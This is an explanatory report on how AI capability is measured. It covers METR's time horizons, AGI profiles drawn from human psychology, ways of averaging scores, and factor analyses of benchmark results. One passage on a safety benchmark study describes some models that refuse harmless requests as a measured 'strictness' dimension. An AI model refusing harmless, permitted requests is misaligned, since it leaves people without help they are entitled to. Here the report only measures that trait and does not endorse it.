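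METR could in principle keep adding longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Three attempts at each of twenty 100-hour tasks would take 6,000 hours, more than twice the total for all human attempts in the original study, and many of those attempts would probably fail. A LessWrong discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, lists cheaper options, such as training AI judges to estimate task length or using records of ordinary work, but adds that many of the new measures would not be in human hours. METR might therefore be able to tell next year whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether an AI's time horizon is above 200 hours.

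On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added more open-ended work and tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The time horizon, meaning the length of the tasks models can finish, has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

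A work week is about 40 hours, more than the old trend predicted. In January Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She guessed 24 hours because growth seemed to be speeding up, and gave only a 20 percent chance to anything above about 40. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but a gap this large is hard to explain without faster growth.

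### Tidy tasks

METR's chart has become one of the best-known in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In Transformer's view, many people who share the chart mean to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

The tasks are a weak basis for that conclusion because they are much tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. None involves cooperating or competing with anyone else, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the situation rarely changes unless the model changes it. Automatic checking matters most because it means reinforcement learning may have lengthened horizons on METR's tasks more than it has improved AI at other work.

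METR accepts much of this. It first published its paper as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and later added "Software" to the title. It also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs.

Kwa and colleagues' main reply is that the tidiness of tasks affects how long the horizon is more than how fast it grows. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", including limited resources, novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and the tidier half. This evidence is useful, though a program could still score even the messiest tasks in the set. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

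Results on the new open-ended tasks give the critics more support. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was unsurprised by the results. Neither task has an answer that a program can easily check, so models that finish a week of programming may still fail at much shorter work that requires judgment.

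### Whose hours count

The time a task takes depends on who does it, so measuring tasks in hours of work is clear only if the worker is specified. METR had outside contractors repeat a few repairs that its staff had already made to its own software. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, because they first had to learn how the software worked.

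The models' success rates on these repairs matched what the contractors' times would predict but were lower than the staff's times would predict. So an AI system that can replace about an hour of a newcomer's work might replace only 3 to 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the project well. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

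METR's averaging creates the opposite bias because it counts only successful attempts, and on the longer tasks, often more than half of the people failed. Suppose three people try a task, one finishes in four hours, and the others give up after eight. METR would call this a four-hour task, although most people would need much longer. If the long tasks are longer than METR estimates, so are the horizons of models that can do them. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

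METR left the failures out because its payment scheme encouraged people to give up quickly and move on to a task where they could expect to earn more. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the human contractors in the same way as for a model, the result was only about an hour and a half, even though METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours. o3 had already passed that figure, but METR considers the figure artificially low. A time horizon uses human time to measure how hard tasks are and doesn't imply that people always succeed at them, so a horizon of two hours doesn't show that a model beats people on two-hour tasks.

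The trend could also be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, because the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones. The error would be larger for recent models than for old ones, so it would change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not check this with the public data and has asked METR for more.

### Fitting the curve

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Above and below that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore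 much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The human times may explain part of the flat stretch. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. These steps make a task longer without making it much harder for an AI.

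Nguyen and Fithian's horizons were also better than METR's at predicting results left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian don't reject the measure, but they recommend publishing each horizon with plots that show how closely the time a task takes humans corresponds to its difficulty for AI.

Technical choices can also affect the results. METR's measurements changed in March 2026 when it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The software that runs the model has some effect too. On the original tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with METR's old software and 78 minutes with the new software.

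METR defends its exponential trend by arguing that it fits the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that would rise to infinity at a certain date. An S-shaped trend would imply that growth will eventually level off. METR sees no sign of this so far, and without a slowdown in the data it can't estimate where growth would level off.

### Time horizons in other fields

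Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of repairs to public software. The horizon again grew exponentially, but it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks over a similar period. They think the difference may arise because annotators estimated the human times instead of measuring them. The annotators seem to have underestimated the times for the easiest repairs most, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too fast.

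METR later looked at fields other than software and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Some tasks that take people seconds, such as simple spatial reasoning, are still hard for AI, while AI can quickly do others that would take people an extremely long time.

Real work inside AI companies seems to have shorter horizons as well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research with horizons that other people had extrapolated from METR's chart by converting scores on Epoch's index into hours. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. Naam is criticizing the extrapolations, so the ratios don't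 show that METR's own measurements are wrong by that much. They suggest that a horizon measured on tidy software tasks shouldn't be applied to research without being tested there.

METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model could have a horizon of a week for programming and a few minutes for another kind of task, so no single number would describe both.

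## Reporting a profile of separate abilities

If a model can finish a week of programming but only a few minutes of some other kind of work, it makes sense to publish both figures. Some researchers would measure intelligence as a whole this way, testing many abilities separately and reporting the scores as a profile, like the grades on a school report. This approach assumes, as Kelly claims, that intelligence has many dimensions, but it can still show where a machine has surpassed people and where it hasn't.

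### Ten abilities from human psychology

The best-known profile comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory summarizes about a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It puts the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Most major IQ tests now follow the theory.

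A standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and built their list from the rest. Each of their ten abilities is worth 10 points, and a total score of 100 percent means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
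|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
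| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability's 10 points are split among several narrower skills. In reasoning, for example, GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for induction and missed the single point for adaptation, which requires using feedback on each attempt to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards.

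The profile is more informative than GPT-5's total score of 57 percent, which doesn't show that the model has nearly full marks for knowledge and none for storing new memories. In a person, that combination would suggest amnesia. A language model can have it because it gets its knowledge from pretraining and doesn't need to remember anything from one conversation to the next. This is the shortage of "Learning IQ" that Kelly noticed.

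Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also means two careful graders can reach different totals.

They also did not give the tests to a sample of people. They say a score of 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, which many well-educated adults couldn't describe. An AI could therefore match a typical well-educated adult and still score below 100 percent.

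In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, so no newer model had an official score. Nothing in their method makes the points equally hard to gain, so the remaining 43 could take much more or much less work than the first 57. The total therefore doesn't support the claim that the framework suggests "we're already halfway to AGI", which appears in the subtitle of *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), an essay by Hiscott and Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's colleagues on the framework. In a later note to the essay, Khoja put the chance of a score of at least 95 at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030.

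### Comparing machines with a sample of people

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a way to fill the gap in human data. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier efforts neither cover all of human cognition nor include robust comparisons with people. Co-author Shane Legg had helped define intelligence as a single quantity in 2007.

Their list also has ten entries, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

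The testing would have three stages:

1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent organization should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent the adult population with at least the equivalent of a high-school education.
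3. For each faculty, the researchers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

A system below the human median on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the people sampled on each. At the 99th percentile on all ten, it would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

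Most people would fail even the middle standard, which requires being above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. The real share must be larger, because people who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others. Percentiles also have the same ceiling as IQ scores.

So far this is mostly a plan, and the paper's only profiles are of three imaginary systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to build new tests. Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), a news digest, mentions a $200,000 hackathon for creating evaluations.

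The two groups also disagree about tools. A developer can make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very long record of earlier work, or for its unreliable recall by letting it search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, since that is what people use and outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it. If a system looks up historical events online, for example, a memory test measures how well it searches instead. They suggest that the people it is compared with should at least have the same tools.

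This choice can greatly change a result, as it did with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness, the software around the model.

### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

A profile is more useful if it can predict how a system will do on new tasks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to make such predictions by rating tasks as well as models. They wrote 18 scales that describe levels of demand from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long a task is. In one classic puzzle, someone moves a marble while a girl is away, and the solver has to say where she will look for it. This puzzle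 might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2. A benchmark average can't show which ability was too low.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on several scales. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. They tested 15 models. To find a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions where no other demand was higher and fitted an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level of demand. The ability is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. LLaMa-3.1-405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

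Unlike a score on Epoch's index, this figure doesn't change when someone adds another model. It should also stay about the same if the test becomes harder. LLaMa's average on the science questions was 62 percent, and adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would lower it to below 40 percent. The curve would hardly change, because the success rate at each level would be the same.

The ratings also show which abilities benchmarks require. The designers of one civil service exam said it measured logical reasoning, but its questions also required considerable ability on most of the other scales. A low score could therefore have several causes.

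To test the predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model that used a question's ratings, including one for how easy the answer is to guess, to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. In random pairs of one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance about 84 percent of the time, on average, when it had trained on similar questions. This fell to 81 percent for tasks it had never seen and 75 percent for entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would give 50 percent, as would using the model's average score, which predicts the same chance for every question.

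Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict success directly from the wording. It did as well as the simple program on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 79 percent on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while the simple program took four seconds to train on a laptop chip.

This is good evidence that the ratings reflect some of the reasons models fail. But the predictions are not accurate enough to guarantee a result on an important task, since the program still ordered one pair in four wrongly on new benchmarks. The predictions got worse mainly for reasoning models, the type developers now rely on most. Zhou and colleagues think more varied and difficult questions would help. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1, often succeeded even at level 5. All the questions were in text, and only about 300 of them were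 useful for measuring social understanding.

*Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses the ratings on 16 of the scales to choose a smaller set of test questions. Zhou and colleagues found that six scales predicted success about as well as the full set. A useful profile may therefore need far fewer numbers than a complete list of abilities.

### Choosing an average

People who publish profiles usually also calculate a total, because a single number is easier to compare. The total depends on the type of average and the weights. Suppose system A scores 90, 90 and 10 on three equally weighted abilities, and system B scores 60 on all three. System A ranks higher by arithmetic mean (63 to 60) but lower by geometric mean (43 to 60).

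| Way of combining the scores | A: 90, 90, 10 | B: 60, 60, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 63 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 43 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 25 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 10 | 60 |

The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by three. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root. The harmonic mean divides three by the sum of 1/90, 1/90 and 1/10, so the lowest score has by far the most influence. A ranks higher under the arithmetic mean but lower under the geometric and harmonic means, although all three weight the scores equally.

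These are all cases of one formula, the generalized mean:

*M* = ((1/*n*) × Σ *sᵢᵖ*)^(1/*p*)

Here *n* is the number of abilities and *sᵢ* is the score on ability *i*. The result is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* approaches negative infinity. With a lower *p*, a high score on one ability compensates less for a low score on another.

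Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is wrong for general intelligence because abilities depend on one another. In people, for example, poor working memory limits reasoning. Fourati's measure is the average of *M* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7 and GPT-5 scores 24, based on an earlier version of the Hendrycks results in which GPT-5's total was 58. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 and its harmonic mean is practically 0.

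Those low figures depend heavily on the number substituted for zero. Any zero makes the geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. Using 1 percent instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to about 39 and its overall score from 24 to about 36. A grader can't really tell 1 percent of human memory from a ten-thousandth of a percent, so a measure that changes this much between the two is hard to trust near zero.

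Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, 10 and 18 percent for two versions of the model, are closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak support because the scores depend on how hard the puzzles are, and an easier set could have produced scores closer to 58.

The underlying argument is better than this evidence for it. Each of A's and B's scores can stand for the chance of success at a step that needs that ability. If a task needs only one ability, and each is equally likely to come up, A succeeds 63 percent of the time and B 60 percent, so the arithmetic mean is the right summary. If every task needs all three abilities in turn, A succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8 percent of the time and B 22 percent, and the geometric mean ranks them in the same order. The right average therefore depends on how tasks combine abilities, which differs from job to job. A model can write code just as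 well without being able to judge music, but a personal assistant that forgets yesterday's instructions will be worse at nearly everything.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90 percent could still have no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

### Human categories and disputed weights

CHC theory separates two abilities when people who are good at one are not always good at the other. Machines may differ from one another in quite different ways. Zhou and colleagues consider "working memory" and "processing speed" not very insightful when applied to AI, yet these two make up a fifth of the Hendrycks total. A list based on human abilities also leaves out abilities that people don't have. Burnell and colleagues mention perceiving by laser and producing images directly, and they expect AI systems to develop other abilities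 that don't fit their list.

One advantage of starting from human psychology is that a developer can't pass by picking only the abilities its system has. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that psychologists settled the CHC categories without any AI verdict in mind. But the audit adds that people must still choose how to adapt the tests, weight the results and certify a pass, and that they should disclose those choices.

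The choice of weights can greatly change a model's measured distance from AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 32 percent. If memory storage didn't count at all, the score would rise to 63 percent. GPT-4 would stay behind in both cases, because GPT-5 does at least as well on all ten abilities.

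Parts of the profile have also become too easy. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics on the Hendrycks scale, so a model that is better at mathematics can't score higher. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but the Hendrycks scale can't show that progress. This is acceptable if the only aim is to tell when a system reaches human level. Zhou and colleagues' scales have no upper limit, so they could keep separating stronger models, but only if someone writes questions hard enough for the higher levels.

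### Who decides whether a system is AGI

For several years this question had contractual consequences. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI to support the development of AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Under a new agreement between the companies, made on October 28, 2025, Microsoft would keep certain special rights until OpenAI said that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the agreement and raises the question of how the panel would decide. A panel can use a whole profile to identify a serious weakness that an average would hide, but its members would still have to agree on what counts as AGI.

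When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society found that neither had specified a definition or a test, and that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the Hendrycks definition, replied to Huang by citing a different standard, a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, in which completing eight would count as strong evidence of generality. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer Society, that because AGI is general, there will probably "never be a single test" for it.

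Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news analysis, reports that fixed terms had by then replaced the AGI trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, so the companies no longer needed to decide whether AGI had been reached. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a concept connected with OpenAI's mission.

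## Whether AI abilities rise together

A profile of ten abilities adds little to a single score if models that are better at one ability are nearly always better at the other nine. If they often aren't, a single score leaves out a lot of information, and Kelly was right that machine intelligence has many dimensions. Researchers can test this by giving many models the same tests and calculating how the scores correlate, as Spearman did with schoolboys.

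### How much one number can explain

The usual method is principal component analysis. It puts all the tests on the same scale, then finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation among models. This sum is the first component. The second accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside the variation specific to each test.

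If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)/*n*

With 12 tests, the share is 8 percent if the tests are unrelated, 54 percent if *r* is 0.5 (roughly the figure for people) and 81 percent if *r* is 0.79. With four unrelated tests it is already 25 percent, so a high share is less impressive when there are few tests.

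### Early studies

Two early studies reached different conclusions. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Correlations between tasks were mostly positive, averaging 0.56, but three factors described the results better than one. Comprehension accounted for 33 percent of the variation, predicting text for 31 percent and reasoning for 17 percent. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse. However, 29 models are very few for 27 tasks, and the statistical fit was poor.

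Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests all correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation, compared with the usual 40 to 50 percent in people. Based on the theory behind most IQ tests, Ilić and Gignac had also expected to find four narrower abilities, but they found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

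The general factor may be stronger in models partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, which makes its scores more reliable. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the shorter tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests were also quite alike. Nine of the 12 came from a single collection of exam questions, and none tested spatial ability.

### Newer studies

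Later studies have also mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one that accounted for 75 percent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found one that accounted for 90 percent among 19 models on five benchmarks.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is probably the most careful of these studies. Zhu fixed the hypotheses before the analysis and used a July 2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, on which 96 entries had scores for all 12 benchmarks. (A model run at two reasoning settings counts as two entries.) The first component accounted for 79 percent of the variation. The four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools did not form a separate factor.

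Whether abilities seem to rise together can depend on the choice of benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor fitted the results badly, while three fitted them well. One of the three was how strictly a model refuses requests. A strict model does well on tests of refusing harmful requests but badly on a test that penalizes refusing harmless ones, so no single number can describe both. But strictness is more a matter of policy than ability, so this is weak evidence against a common factor in ability.

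| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component: 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component: 79% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 | One factor: 47%; three factors: 77% |

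These percentages come from different methods and are only roughly comparable. The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu found one factor using a strict rule, which counts a factor only if it explains more of the variation in scores than a factor from random data would. Zhu cites another 2026 study that used a looser rule and found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

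### What is left after the first component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component, general capability, explained only about half of the variation in the benchmark scores behind Epoch's capability index. The second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI. This pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents, which suggests that a developer's priorities can give its models a distinctive mix of strengths and weaknesses.

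Krakauer also removed the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations between tests were negative. He concluded that beneath the general factor, more ability of one kind "comes at the expense of another". But the arithmetic of removing the component would produce much the same result without any trade-offs. His first component weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. The remainders must then add up to about zero for each model, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on others. With five tests, this alone makes the average correlation between the remainders about −0.25, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

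Zhu tested how much information a single number loses. He hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either one factor or three. With the linear methods that predicted best, three factors did better than one, but on the benchmarks of professional work the gain was only about 4 percent of the variation in scores. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. A single number therefore seems to lose fairly little information for models and tests like these.

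### Why abilities can correlate without a common cause

Newer models are usually better at everything, and this alone can create a strong correlation. Take four imaginary models:

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 80 |

Within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at vision. But across all four models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.95, because both rose between 2023 and 2026. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

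Krakauer and Zhu both tried to remove this effect by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The share of variation explained by Krakauer's first component fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu's first factor fell from about 75 to 60 percent of the variation that benchmarks have in common. Release date therefore accounts for a good deal of the common factor, but most of it remains. Models of similar age that are better at one thing still tend to be better at others.

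Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialize. The first component explained 92 percent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77 percent among those released in the next six months. But each group had only seven models, so one or two unusual ones could account for the drop.

Size has a similar effect to age. Zhu reports that Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for the number of parameters and saw the average correlation fall from 0.64 to 0.48. Models also have similar designs and learn from much the same internet text. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and point out that many were modified or merged versions of a few originals. Counting these as independent makes a pattern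 look better established than it is.

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for their data. The one that best predicted held-out answers combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark, though its lead was small. They also found that gains on one benchmark from making models larger could come with worse performance on another.

These points affect what the common factor is, without making it an illusion. Expensive cars tend to have better brakes, quieter cabins and better stereos. A factor analysis of cars would therefore find a strong general factor, but no single part of the car would be responsible for it. The factor would mostly reflect how much the maker spent.

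Psychologists have argued about the human general factor in the same way for a century. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical pattern, which few dispute, from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how the pattern could arise without such a capacity. If the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test uses a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 25/50 = 0.5. Correlations among real mental tests are about as high, so a model with no general ability can produce them.

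Epoch describes two possible explanations for why AI abilities rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialized training data as somewhat stronger evidence.

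An index works in both worlds for comparing existing models on familiar kinds of tasks. It is less reliable for predicting performance on a task that developers have never worked on. In a deep world, a model with a high score should do well on that task too, but in a contingent world it may not.

### Giving IQ tests to AI

Many people have given IQ tests to language models. In *IQ Progression of Large Language Models*, Jaš (2025) analyzed scores on a test from Mensa Norway and on another that was not online. The scores rose steeply, and recent models sometimes did better than highly capable people.

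Such a score shows how a model's answers compare with people's on those puzzles. But as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, a machine may lack the other abilities that go along with a high score in people.

Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such a link in machines using puzzles based on Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people complete a grid of patterns. The models' scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average performance on ordinary benchmarks, but a strong correlation (0.87) with their scores on ARC-AGI-2, which has similar puzzles. These figures come from at most ten models, so they are very uncertain, but they suggest that the puzzles may measure something much narrower in a machine than in a person.

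The format also affected scores. People solved about 81 percent of the picture puzzles but only 43 or 44 percent of a version written in symbols. Models did better with text than with pictures. Converting the pictures into text may therefore turn a test that favors people into one that favors machines.

Other IQ-style questions are too easy to separate the models. In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), all eight models got full marks on the knowledge questions, possibly because they knew the answers. The paper treats the scores as a sign that the test is meaningless, because the chance of guessing every answer correctly is about one in 10¹²⁰, but that is only evidence that the models weren't guessing.

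Practice also makes test scores harder to interpret. A psychologist would not trust the IQ score of someone who had practiced on thousands of similar puzzles, and a language model may have had the same kind of practice. *Defining Intelligence* emphasizes the capacity to complete new tasks, and argues that current training is likely to produce "artificial achievement" or expertise instead. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "general ability" partly because they think it is still an open question whether models have intelligence or only achievement or expertise.

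### Jaggedness

Many researchers describe AI as jagged, meaning that its abilities are uneven compared with those of people. Haznitrama and colleagues give clear examples. In one of their tests, the test-taker searches for tokens hidden in boxes, opening one box at a time and trying not to reopen boxes that cannot contain a token. Eleven people working from memory averaged 0.96 out of a possible 1 on the easy picture version and 0.88 on the hard one.

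People mostly struggled to remember where they had looked. The models did not need to remember anything, because the testers gave them a full record of their moves, but they struggled to use the information they were given. Several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy picture version, and its score varied widely over three identical runs. GPT-5's score on pictures rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the testers added text, although the text contained no new information.

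Those models are from 2025, and individual gaps can close quickly, as the gap on ARC-AGI-3's simple games did between July and September 2026. But new gaps keep appearing. In METR's November results, models that could finish a week of programming failed to design a single useful test of AI.

This may seem to contradict the evidence for a common factor. It doesn't, because correlations among models depend only on how models differ from one another. Suppose three models and a typical person get these scores:

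| | Graduate science | Programming | Finding tokens in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Model B | 60 | 55 | 15 |
| Model C | 90 | 85 | 25 |
| Typical person | 25 | 5 | 95 |

Among the three models, every pair of tests has a correlation of 1, and one factor accounts for all the variation. Yet model C is far ahead of the person at science and programming and far behind at finding tokens. All three models are bad at finding tokens, but this doesn't affect the correlations because calculating a correlation removes each test's average.

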